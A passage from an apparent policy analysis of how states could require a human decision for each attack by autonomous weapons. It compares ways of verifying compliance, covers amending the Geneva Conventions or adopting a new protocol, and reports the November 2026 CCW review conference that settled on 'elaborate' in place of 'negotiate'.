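Newer cryptography could reduce what states have to reveal. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which each warhead has a sealed digital "passport" recording events such as movement and maintenance. The owner uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the data satisfy a rule without disclosing them. The system can also hide how many warheads it tracks. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would reveal more. The times attached to its stored codes would show when and how often a control station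 had attacked, although they describe the codes themselves as gibberish to a thief.

For drones, such a proof might show that a sealed record contained an approval given by an authorised officer before the weapon fired. This would suit routine checks because nobody would have to watch the video. The proof would not show whether the officer should have recognised a bus in the video, so investigators of a disputed strike would still need to watch it.

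*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each military system and fitting it with hardware that tests an engagement against the mission's written rules before allowing it. For some classes of engagement, the separate systems of several designated officers would all have to agree. An inquiry could then establish who authorised an attack, under which orders and on what data. However, the officers' systems could agree automatically by applying rules the officers had approved earlier, which would not satisfy a requirement for a human decision on each attack. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

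All these designs are at an early stage. Altmann wrote in 2024 that glass boxes still needed development and testing, and nothing published since appears to report a trial with serving forces.

### Rules that have no inspectors

Demanding so much proof may be a mistake. Most of the law of war, including the rules on distinction and proportionality, has no inspectors, and few people think those rules worthless for that reason. Gubrud and Altmann themselves observe that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, although none of these bans has compliance measures.

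Such rules work mainly through a state's own institutions. An army that accepted the per-engagement rule would teach it to operators, who could then refuse an order to switch off the approval step. Its procurement officials would specify weapons with that step, and its lawyers would look for it when reviewing new weapons. Software suppliers would matter a good deal because, as the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues, software ultimately determines whether a weapon can be shown to behave predictably. Prosecutors could charge a commander who ignored the rule if national law made that a crime, as Gubrud and Altmann recommend. These measures could work without foreign inspectors, but only if the government wanted to comply.

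Arms control treaties often lack inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) studied 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues consider treaties without oversight fragile, but their figures do not show whether states break such treaties more often.

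The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the strongest verification systems. Its inspectors visit declared production and storage sites, take samples and check states' annual declarations against trade and facility records, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Members can also demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of a state they suspect, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none ever has. The blinding-laser protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors, yet states have generally complied with it.

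Inspection suits chemical weapons because factories and chemicals leave physical traces. The laser ban can work without inspection partly because states gave up so little by accepting it. A rule requiring a human decision for each attack has neither advantage, since a software setting leaves few traces and a side that cheats under heavy jamming could gain a lot. The ban on biological weapons, which also has no formal verification, is a more worrying precedent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls it "notoriously violated".

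Under the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, states report on their stocks, and a monitor run by campaign groups unofficially checks whether they comply. Similar groups could document drone strikes but could rarely find out who had approved them.

### Compared with "context-appropriate" control

Gubrud argues that a requirement for a human decision in each use of force may be checkable even if a ban on autonomous weapons is not. Investigators would only have to establish whether a person approved a particular strike, not what the drone was capable of. With a sealed recording, they could usually answer that question yes or no.

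Under the standard in the GGE's rolling text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", investigators could have a complete and accurate recording of a munition's launch and two-hour search and still disagree about whether the circumstances called for more control. Sauer favours a context-dependent approach because no single standard suits every weapon and mission, but he would add minimum standards for particular cases. If states agreed on such standards and published them, investigators could check compliance against them, but the rolling text does not contain any.

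The ICRC's limits are more precise than the per-engagement rule, but checking compliance with its limits on targets would require much the same records. Wreckage can show that a weapon hit a bus rather than a tank. However, the limits on targets apply only to autonomous weapons, so a state accused of breaking them could answer that a person had chosen the bus by mistake. Investigators would then have to establish who chose the target, without a rule that obliged the state to show an approval.

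The per-engagement rule is therefore easier to check than "context-appropriate" control, provided that states keep records and hand them over. If they don't, investigators have only wreckage and witnesses under either rule, and can prove a violation only in unusually clear cases. The advantage also shrinks if the treaty requires more than a bare approval. The illustrative clause requires that the operator have "current information" and enough time to refuse, which are again partly matters of degree. If the treaty set a minimum review time, investigators could check it against the recording.

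## Why the Geneva Conventions are hard to amend

A minimum review time or a duty to keep sealed records would restrain an army only if states wrote it into a treaty and the army's government joined. Adding such rules to the Geneva Conventions could mean amending the four treaties of 1949, amending Additional Protocol I, or adopting a new protocol alongside them. States have never amended the 1949 treaties, and they have changed only a technical annex of Additional Protocol I. They have adopted new protocols at two conferences, which ended in 1977 and 2005.

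### Amending the 1949 Conventions

The Geneva Conventions have clauses on signing, joining and leaving, but none on amendment, so general treaty law applies. A state that wants to amend a treaty with many parties has to notify all of them, all of them may take part in the negotiations, and the amended version binds only those that accept it. These rules appear in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which doesn't cover older treaties such as the Geneva Conventions. But Distefano and Henry's *Final Provisions, Including the Martens Clause* explains that the rules largely restate custom, which does apply to them.

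If 120 of the 196 parties accepted a new article requiring a human decision on each engagement, the other 76 would still be bound only by the existing Conventions. In a war between a state that had accepted the article and one that had not, only the old text would apply. The amendment would therefore achieve no more than a separate protocol with the same 120 parties, and it would leave two versions of the Conventions in force.

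Governments used to replace the Geneva treaties instead of amending them, as they did with the 1864 convention on wounded soldiers in 1906 and again in 1929, according to the ICRC's list of diplomatic conferences. The conference that wrote the present four conventions sat from 21 April to 12 August 1949, according to its *Final Act of the Diplomatic Conference of Geneva, 12 August 1949* (1949). No more than 49 delegations voted on any of the texts. Replacing the conventions today to add a rule on targeting would mean persuading nearly four times as many states to join the new versions, and the 1949 Conventions are poorly suited to such a rule anyway.

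### Amending Additional Protocol I

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, would be a more natural place for the rule. Article 97 sets out how to amend the protocol (reprinted in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). Any party may propose an amendment by sending the text to the depositary, the government that keeps a treaty's official records and notifies the parties of changes. The Swiss Federal Council is the depositary for the Conventions and all three protocols. After consulting the parties and the ICRC, it decides whether to call a conference.

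Switzerland must also invite the parties to the 1949 Conventions that never joined the Protocol, so the United States could help negotiate changes to a treaty that does not bind it. Article 97 does not specify what majority is needed to adopt an amendment or when it would enter into force, so the conference would have to decide both.

Article 98 sets out a quicker procedure for amending Annex I, which covers matters such as identity cards for medical staff and the lights and radio signals of medical aircraft. Two-thirds of the parties voting at a conference can adopt a change. It then takes effect for every party that has not opted out, unless a third of the parties object within a year. States began revising the annex this way in 1989, adopted the changes in November 1993 and had them in force by March 1994.

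A drafter could borrow this procedure for a protocol on autonomous weapons, putting the general rule in the main text and details such as minimum review times in an annex. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Wartime Artificial Intelligence* reports a warning from Mark Klamberg, a law professor at Stockholm University, that new international rules on AI in warfare may come too slowly and fail to keep up with the technology. Using the procedure would partly address that concern. Governments would probably accept it less readily than they did for signal lights, because a review time could decide whether a strike succeeds.

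### Adopting a new protocol

Neither the Conventions nor the existing protocols contain a procedure for adopting another protocol. In practice the ICRC has prepared a draft and Switzerland has called a conference. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Official Documents Diplomatic Conference on the Adoption of a Third Protocol* (2012), Switzerland's record of the 2005 conference, shows how this works:

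1. The ICRC sent Switzerland a first draft, which Switzerland passed to the parties in July 2000. A second draft followed in October.
2. After years of delay, Switzerland appointed a special ambassador in March 2005 to sound out governments, and held informal talks with them in September.
3. In November it invited every party to the Conventions to a conference the next month.
4. The conference adopted its own rules of procedure, based on a Swiss draft. Delegations had to try for general agreement, but if that failed they could adopt the protocol by two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that at least half of the participating states were in favour.

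Strictly, the last condition required a majority of the participating states, or 73 of the 144 present. States that abstained did not count as voting.

Adopting a treaty only settles its text. A state becomes bound when it ratifies the treaty after signing it, or accedes without having signed. Additional Protocol I entered into force six months after two states had ratified or acceded. A fourth protocol with the same clause could be in force within a year of its adoption, though perhaps for only two countries.

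A state can join a later protocol without joining the earlier ones. The United States and Israel have stayed out of Additional Protocol I but joined Additional Protocol III in 2007. They could likewise join a fourth protocol without accepting the first. If states instead amended Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a government outside that protocol would have to accept the whole treaty to be bound by the new rule.

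### From 1949 to 2005

| Treaty | Adopted | Vote | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Convention | 12 August 1949 | 47 to 0, 1 abstention | 21 October 1950 |
| Second Convention | 12 August 1949 | 48 to 0, 1 abstention | 21 October 1950 |
| Third Convention | 12 August 1949 | 49 to 0 | 21 October 1950 |
| Fourth Convention | 12 August 1949 | 47 to 0, 2 abstentions | 21 October 1950 |
| Additional Protocols I and II | 8 June 1977 | Consensus | 7 December 1978 |
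| Additional Protocol III | 8 December 2005 | 98 to 27, 10 abstentions | 14 January 2007 |

The two 1977 protocols took most of a decade to complete. The ICRC presented drafts to government experts in 1972 and published a revised version, *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973), with a commentary. The diplomatic conference opened in February 1974 and met in four sessions. Delegations voted on many articles separately before adopting each protocol by consensus. Article 57 passed by 90 votes to none with four abstentions. Article 1, which treats wars of national liberation as wars between states, passed by 87 to 1 with 11 abstentions.

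The United States signed Additional Protocol I that December. But in 1987 President Ronald Reagan told the Senate that he would not submit it for approval, mainly because he thought its treatment of liberation movements and irregular fighters would help terrorists. A protocol may therefore go unratified even after a government has spent four years negotiating it and has signed it.

The conference also dropped a draft article that would have limited reservations, which are statements a state makes to exclude or change a rule as it applies to itself. According to Gaudreau, the article would have prohibited reservations to certain fundamental provisions and made all other reservations lapse after five years unless the state renewed them. A drafter of the per-engagement rule might want to revive it. Without such a limit, a government could join the protocol with a reservation exempting weapons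 that have lost their radio link, and the only restriction would be general treaty law, which forbids reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose.

Additional Protocol III was hard to adopt even though it only adds an emblem. Distefano and Henry write that Israel abstained on three of the four Conventions in 1949 because of the emblem question. According to an ICRC history, a Red Cross working group took up the problem in 1977 and closed four years later without a breakthrough, and discussions resumed in 1992. The Swiss foreign minister later recalled that political events halted the process in 2000, when a draft was days from adoption.

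By 2005, Switzerland's consultations had found no opposition to the draft protocol on a new emblem itself, only disagreement about timing. Consensus still failed because Israel and Syria could not agree on humanitarian access to the Golan Heights, according to Swissinfo's *New Red Cross emblem leaves bitter taste*. Pakistan and Yemen proposed thirteen amendments with the support of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, but lost by 72 votes to 35. The conference then adopted the protocol by 98 votes to 27, with China, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among those against. The protocol needed 84 votes in favour, so it would have failed if fifteen delegations had switched from yes to no.

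Syria did not have to join the treaty, though its ambassador complained that the majority had "imposed" a matter of humanitarian law on a minority. The vote shows that Geneva conferences can adopt a text without consensus, which CCW conferences cannot do in practice. It also shows that an unrelated dispute can endanger a harmless text. A protocol on autonomous weapons would face opponents who object to its substance as well.

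### The states outside Additional Protocol I

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The ICRC had counted 169 in April 2010, only six fewer. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey never signed. In an article on India, The Wire suggests that the reasons for this kind of caution include domestic politics and the burden of new obligations.

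Russia, China, Britain, France and Ukraine are all parties to the Protocol, so it applies to the war between Russia and Ukraine, the source of most recent evidence on autonomous drones. It does not apply as a treaty to the 2026 war on Iran, because none of the three main belligerents has joined. It also would not apply as a treaty to a war between India and Pakistan.

The per-engagement rule would have the same gaps if states added it to the Protocol. Customary law fills many of these gaps for the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but it would not fill them for the new rule until states generally followed it and believed that the law required them to. A separate protocol open to every party to the Conventions would avoid this problem, but it would need its own definitions of "attack" and "military objective", because states such as the United States have not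 accepted the Protocol's definitions as treaty law.

Article 96 of the Protocol is relevant to the fear that an army that keeps the rule will lose to one that doesn't. Between a party and a state that has not joined, the Protocol applies only if that state "accepts and applies" it. If a fourth protocol had the same clause, a party would not have to follow the rule against an enemy that had refused to join. The clause would not help against an enemy that joined and then broke the rule. It would also leave the rule without force in many of the wars where fully autonomous weapons are most likely to appear, because the governments that want these weapons are the least likely to join.

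### Failed attempts since 2005

In 2011 an international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference gave Switzerland and the ICRC the task of trying to get states to meet regularly about compliance with humanitarian law. The Conventions have no forum for this, although treaties on less important subjects do. After four years of consultations, Switzerland and the ICRC proposed voluntary meetings at which states would discuss general themes and report on their own practice, with no power to judge a particular war. States failed to agree on the proposal in December 2015, and further talks among governments ended without agreement in 2018.

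The proposal would have imposed almost no obligations, so its failure is discouraging. But the talks required consensus, which let a few reluctant governments block it. The failure is better evidence against negotiating by consensus than against holding a conference that can vote.

Article 7 of Additional Protocol I allows a meeting of the parties to consider general problems if a majority of them approve. In *Article 7 of Additional Protocol I*, Dinstein wrote in the 2000s that nobody had used this procedure, and recommended it as a way to agree on the meaning of unclear provisions without changing the text. Such a meeting could discuss whether the duty to cancel an attack requires a working radio link. It could not create the proposed rule requiring a human decision for each attack, because participants would only be interpreting existing law. Dinstein also thought a meeting without consensus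 would be a failure.

Switzerland, the depositary of the Geneva Conventions, has had difficulty holding conferences of the parties on a particular conflict. Its meetings on the territories Israel occupies lasted 17 minutes in 1999 and two and a half hours in 2001. In March 2025 it cancelled another conference on the occupied Palestinian territory, which the UN General Assembly had asked it to hold, because the parties were too divided. Given this caution, Switzerland is unlikely to call a conference on autonomous weapons without wide support in advance.

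States also passed up a chance to negotiate a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions on protecting the environment in armed conflict. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission submitted draft principles on the subject. The General Assembly took note of them but did not call a conference to negotiate a protocol, according to the Cleveland Expert Meetings' *White Paper on the Need to Strengthen International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

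The General Assembly regularly discusses the protocols but cannot amend them. Its legal committee last discussed them between 15 and 19 October 2026. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page lists reports from 26 states, up from the 19 that responded for the United Nations' *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024). The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were not among the 26.

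### The fear of reopening settled law

The Cleveland white paper came out of four meetings between September and November 2024, where some thirty specialists discussed whether humanitarian law needed updating for 21st-century warfare. They largely agreed that a new treaty was not the right response, at least in the immediate future. They noted that governments had become more reluctant to accept limits on their security policies, in what some call a "new Cold War", and that the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons was almost the only recent progress on treaties in this field. Several also feared that negotiations could lead to revisions that would "water down or weaken" the Conventions. Many preferred non-binding instruments, such as expert manuals and updated ICRC commentaries.

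Yet the same experts endorsed the ICRC's recommendation that states make new law prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. This does not necessarily contradict the white paper's general advice against treaties, which exempts the areas "noted above". But it gives the proposed protocol little support, because the ICRC has not asked for human approval of each engagement and the experts did not recommend putting the new law in a Geneva protocol.

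They are also a narrow sample. Most of the 26 people listed worked for American institutions, including two lawyers at the State Department, and none represented an institution in Russia, China or India. Their discussions followed a rule against attributing views to individuals, so outsiders don't know which participants held which fears.

The fear of reopening the Conventions is much older than the white paper. Dinstein wrote two decades ago that many states thought using Article 97 would open a "Pandora's Box".

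The fear that a conference would weaken the existing texts seems exaggerated. A majority cannot remove an existing duty from states that don't accept the change. In 2005, delegations adopted Additional Protocol III exactly as the ICRC had drafted it, despite thirteen proposed amendments, and left the earlier treaties unchanged. A conference on a separate protocol would not have Article 57 of Additional Protocol I on its agenda.

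Negotiations could do more damage to the meaning of existing rules. Under pressure to defend their weapons, governments might state for the record that current law requires no human control after launch. If enough did, it would be harder to defend the ICRC's stricter reading of Article 57 or the claim that such duties are customary law. A new rule could even imply that human approval was previously optional and remains so for states that don't join. The cuts to the GGE's text in September 2026, and Turkey's narrow reading of what remained, give some idea of the risk.

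Drafters could limit the damage with a clause stating that nothing in the protocol weakens obligations under the Conventions, Additional Protocol I or customary law. That would prevent the crudest arguments, though governments could still dispute what those obligations are. The ICRC has accepted much the same risk in the CCW, so the risk is a reason to avoid any talks that are likely to end in a weak text, rather than Geneva protocols in particular.

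### Leaving the landmine treaty

The political climate has worsened since the Cleveland meetings. Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025. By the end of February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had all left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal during a war, so it announced that it was suspending the mine treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for.

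The five governments that left the mine treaty had supported humanitarian disarmament, and they would probably ask whether the per-engagement rule would hinder them in a war with Russia. About 160 states remain in the treaty, and *UN report warns about persistent use of anti-personnel mines* (Counter-IED Report, June 2026) described a UN appeal for more states to adhere to it. The withdrawals therefore show that countries near Russia are turning against limits on weapons they may need, but they do not show that states in general have turned against such treaties.

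The mine treaty, unlike Additional Protocol I, binds its members even against an enemy that has not joined: they promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Russia has not joined, so Finland would have had to fight without mines against an army that used them. Finland also had to leave the treaty before it could stockpile mines. A rule requiring a human decision for each attack, with a clause like Article 96 of Additional Protocol I, would bind neither side in a war between Finland and Russia if Russia had not joined. Finland could also own weapons with an autonomous mode before any such war, so it would have less reason to leave.

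Leaving would also take longer. The mine treaty requires six months' notice, and Additional Protocol I requires a year. If the departing state is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict or occupation is over. A fourth protocol could copy these terms, which would stop a government from dropping the rule just as the fighting became difficult but might also deter cautious governments from joining.

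### The best case for the Geneva route

All 196 parties to the Conventions could attend a conference on a fourth protocol and later join the protocol. In 2005, 144 attended the conference on the third. If all of them had voted, the two-thirds rule would have required 96 votes for adoption, and 49 votes could have blocked it, so the United States and Russia could not have stopped the text by themselves. The ability to vote is an advantage over the CCW, but other diplomatic conferences have it too.

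The ICRC's standing is harder to replace. It prepared the drafts behind all three protocols, and the rules of the 2005 conference made its text the basis for discussion and let its experts take part. Governments that distrust one another may accept a Red Cross draft more readily than one from a rival. Switzerland's foreign minister told the conference that Switzerland, too, regards calling on states to develop humanitarian law as its traditional task.

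A Geneva protocol could also cover civil wars. Most articles of the Conventions and their existing protocols do not apply to civil wars, although the Swiss government's *The Geneva Conventions in Five Points* presents these treaties as setting minimum standards for all armed conflicts. Drafters could make the new rule apply as widely as Common Article 3, so that it covers a government's drone strikes on rebels as well as attacks on another state.

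The new protocol could also build on duties in Additional Protocol I. Parties to that treaty must provide legal advisers for their commanders, teach the treaty to their troops, and prosecute grave breaches, which it treats as war crimes. They may owe compensation for violations they commit. Negotiators could extend these duties to the new rule and make it a grave breach to wilfully bypass the approval step if doing so killed civilians.

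The Protocol provides for a fifteen-member International Fact-Finding Commission, which could in principle examine the sealed recording of a disputed strike. However, the Commission can investigate only where the states concerned have accepted its role, and it publishes its findings only if all of them ask. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. Investigators would need stronger powers to check whether a person had approved each engagement.

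The hardest part would be getting states to join after a conference vote, because governments that lost the vote would stay out. Four years after its adoption, 52 states had joined the protocol on the red crystal, which places no burden on armies. A protocol on autonomous weapons would require far more of them. Switzerland would also need a draft to circulate. In 2000 and 2005 it had one from the ICRC, but in 2026 the ICRC is asking states to negotiate on autonomous weapons in the CCW instead.

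## Other treaty routes and how states have voted

The ICRC wants governments to negotiate within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), one of three treaty routes outside the Geneva Conventions. Willing states could also write their own treaty, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or the UN General Assembly could set up negotiations. Any of these treaties could require human approval of each engagement, but the routes differ in which governments have a say.

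| | CCW protocol | Stand-alone treaty | General Assembly process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The CCW's 128 parties | States that choose to come | All UN members |
| How they decide | Consensus | By vote if necessary | By vote, unless the Assembly asks for consensus |
| Results | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 | Arms trade, 2013; nuclear weapons, 2017 |
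| Main weakness | One state can block everything | Major military powers often stay out | Opponents can attend, slow the talks and still not join |

### Lasers in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2011

CCW states adopted the protocol on blinding lasers by consensus. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its position shortly before the 1995 conference. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report that draws on the UN's documents. The parties include the United States, Russia and China. The CCW's main attraction is that the governments whose armies would have to change take part in the negotiations, and if they accept a protocol they may well join it.

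The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) makes decisions by consensus, so any member state can block a proposal, and agreement is rare. Since 1996, its members have adopted only one new protocol, on clearing unexploded munitions.

In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. It would have banned those made before 1980 but let armies keep using many newer ones. About 50 states rejected it. Many of them had already accepted the stricter 2008 treaty and feared that a weaker text would make the weapons acceptable again. Their opposition blocked the draft, which shows that states wanting strict rules can also use the veto. If the CCW produces a protocol that requires only "context-appropriate" control, supporters of the per-engagement rule may face the same choice between a weak protocol that the major powers accept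 and no protocol.

### Talks since 2014

CCW states began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up the GGE two years later. Their 2021 review conference ended without progress because Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding measures (The Japan Times, 2021). In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a legal instrument by 2026. Later that year the parties asked the GGE only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the group would just continue to gather ideas. The GGE adopted its elements on 4 September 2026, ten weeks before the next review conference.

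### What governments wanted in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The seven states that had proposed a new CCW protocol, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, wanted the GGE to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft by the end of that year. About a dozen states backed this deadline. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a slower proposal, for a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the main news agencies also reported that most states favoured binding rules.

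The United States asked for a non-binding text. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could update such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the review conference in 2031.

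The claim about speed is weak, because the American plan allowed about three years for just the first version of a nonbinding text. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty took 15 months from the first conference in Oslo to its adoption. The landmine treaty entered into force less than two and a half years after Canada proposed it in October 1996.

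Russia repeated that existing law is enough. Jurist reports that Russia cited an earlier paper in which it asked the GGE to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations.

The positions of France and Germany are unclear. The Guardian reported on 6 November that both were among 50 states that had called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, and that Britain had not joined them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Two weeks later the same newspaper listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*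 (2026). Perhaps France and Germany wanted formal negotiations with a deadline but had not decided to accept a binding result. The second report also describes China and Iran as willing to consider a protocol, although China had abstained in a General Assembly vote on the subject three weeks earlier.

### The dispute over observers

The conference nearly failed to discuss weapons. By long-standing custom, observers such as the European Union and the ICRC may speak in CCW debates, and the EU has used its time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

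At two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, Russia refused to accept an agenda unless observers spoke only in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted a guarantee that the slot would end if any state complained of a breach, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany objected that one delegation would take over some of the conference president's powers, and Britain thought a late slot implied that observers had nothing to add. The United States, the other main opponent of a treaty, also opposed Russia's conditions. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

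Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference itself on its opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The stalling was still the main news on the last scheduled day, as Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) shows. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were seeking a text everyone could accept.

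The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of a review conference, and they dropped the opening part of the final declaration. Much of the drafting took place in private. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because the talks had excluded several countries that are not parties to the CCW.

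The 2005 conference on the red crystal offers some encouragement to proponents of a Geneva protocol, because delegations there could still vote after an unrelated dispute had broken the consensus. In the CCW, a dispute about speaking slots used up much of a week.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold gives the fullest account of how the proposal for a protocol weakened:

- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
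- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.
- During the night this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

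The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also says states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

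Campaigners called the result watered down, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

The change of verb probably matters less than those reacting to it have suggested. Even if the GGE had been given a mandate to negotiate, Russia or the United States could have refused the finished protocol two years later. Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the GGE could now meet its mandate with a text that only explains existing law.

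### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The GGE must produce the instrument by consensus and report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028. It will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to the weapons, which measures would help states follow that law, and whether states need to codify or develop it. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

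The group will continue to meet for ten days a year, as the United States proposed, rather than the 15 in the plan for a protocol by 2028. In 2027 it will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will report on progress to the parties' annual meeting, which runs from 10 to 12 November.

This still goes beyond the 2023 mandate, because the group must now write the instrument and not only list its elements. The per-engagement rule could enter only as a development of the law, since existing law does not contain it. The rule also fits poorly with the elements the conference endorsed. Their definition of autonomous weapons excludes any case where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing. A weapon that always met the rule would therefore probably fall outside the instrument, and the other provisions are based on the assumption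 that weapons that do not meet it can be lawful. An advocate of the rule would have to ask the GGE to prohibit nearly everything it has spent three years working out how to regulate.

### Treaties among willing states

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to go elsewhere. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other states to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

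Both treaties followed failures in the CCW. In May 1996, CCW states tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Austria supplied a draft, and delegations settled the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left without joining when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed.

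The cluster munitions treaty began after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree to start negotiations. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. Russia joined neither treaty, and neither group of states had to weaken its text to make it acceptable to Russia.

A group seeking binding rules on autonomous weapons would have a good number of states to start with. Fifty states signed the October statement, and an overlapping group of 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument at a meeting in Costa Rica in 2023, as the ICRC noted at the time. But such a process also needs a government to run it. After the 2021 review conference failed, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, saw the same conditions that had led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.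 Five years later, no government appears to have started a process.

One reason may be that autonomous weapons have fewer visible victims than mines did. In the 1990s mines were killing or maiming thousands of people a year, and surgeons and deminers could describe the injuries. Few deaths from weapons that chose their own targets are publicly known, and people dispute the details of most of them. Another reason is that governments have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. They knew what a mine was, but a stand-alone conference on autonomous weapons would first have to agree on which drones it was discussing. The CCW's definition would help with that, even if the states using it had given up on the CCW.

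A treaty that forbade members to help anyone use a banned weapon might also prevent a NATO country from sharing target data with American forces. Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty addresses this problem by letting members take part in joint operations with states that have not joined. A treaty containing the per-engagement rule would need a similar provision, and negotiators would have to decide whether an officer from a member state could launch an ally's munition knowing that nobody would approve its strikes.

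### A General Assembly process

The UN General Assembly offers a middle way, since every member state may take part and no single state can block a vote. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty used it to get past a veto. The Assembly had called the negotiations under a consensus rule, which allowed Iran, North Korea and Syria to block the final text in March 2013. A few days later, supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United States voted for it, and Russia and China abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, but the United States signed and never ratified it.

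States also negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons under a UN General Assembly mandate, at a conference that could adopt a text by vote. They adopted it by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part and none has joined.

A draft on autonomous weapons would probably fall between the arms trade treaty and the nuclear treaty. The arms trade treaty regulates sales that most governments regard as legitimate, so large exporters could accept it. A ban on all unapproved engagements would be closer to the nuclear treaty, because states that have the weapons would have to stop using them in the way they find most useful. The two-tier approach might attract more of those states.

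Some governments prefer the CCW because the major powers have to agree. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan asked for effective rules instead of legally binding provisions, and said that all the countries concerned, including those with advanced technology, needed to take part. If neighbouring China, Russia and North Korea all refused to join a treaty, it would restrict Japan's forces but none of the forces Japan worries about.

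### The votes of 2025 and 2026

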